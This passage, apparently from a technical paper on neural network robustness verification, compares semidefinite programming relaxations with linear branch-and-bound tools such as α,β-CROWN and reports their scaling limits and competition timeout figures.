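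The main argument against full semidefinite programs is that they scale poorly. Chiu and colleagues consider them impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with low-rank solvers and GPUs. They also say these programs take too long to compute the pre-activation bounds, so semidefinite verifiers have to get them from linear methods. Both these bounds and the semidefinite relaxation get looser as networks get deeper.

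Linear branch and bound also leaves some queries undecided. Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries for convolutional networks trained to be certifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, 2,994 queries timed out, including 14% of the queries for one network. The competition used 60 queries from this set, deliberately including many hard ones, and the best tool decided 38. A tighter bound at each node would be most useful on queries like these, but the networks have far more than 10,000 neurons, which is too many for a full semidefinite program.
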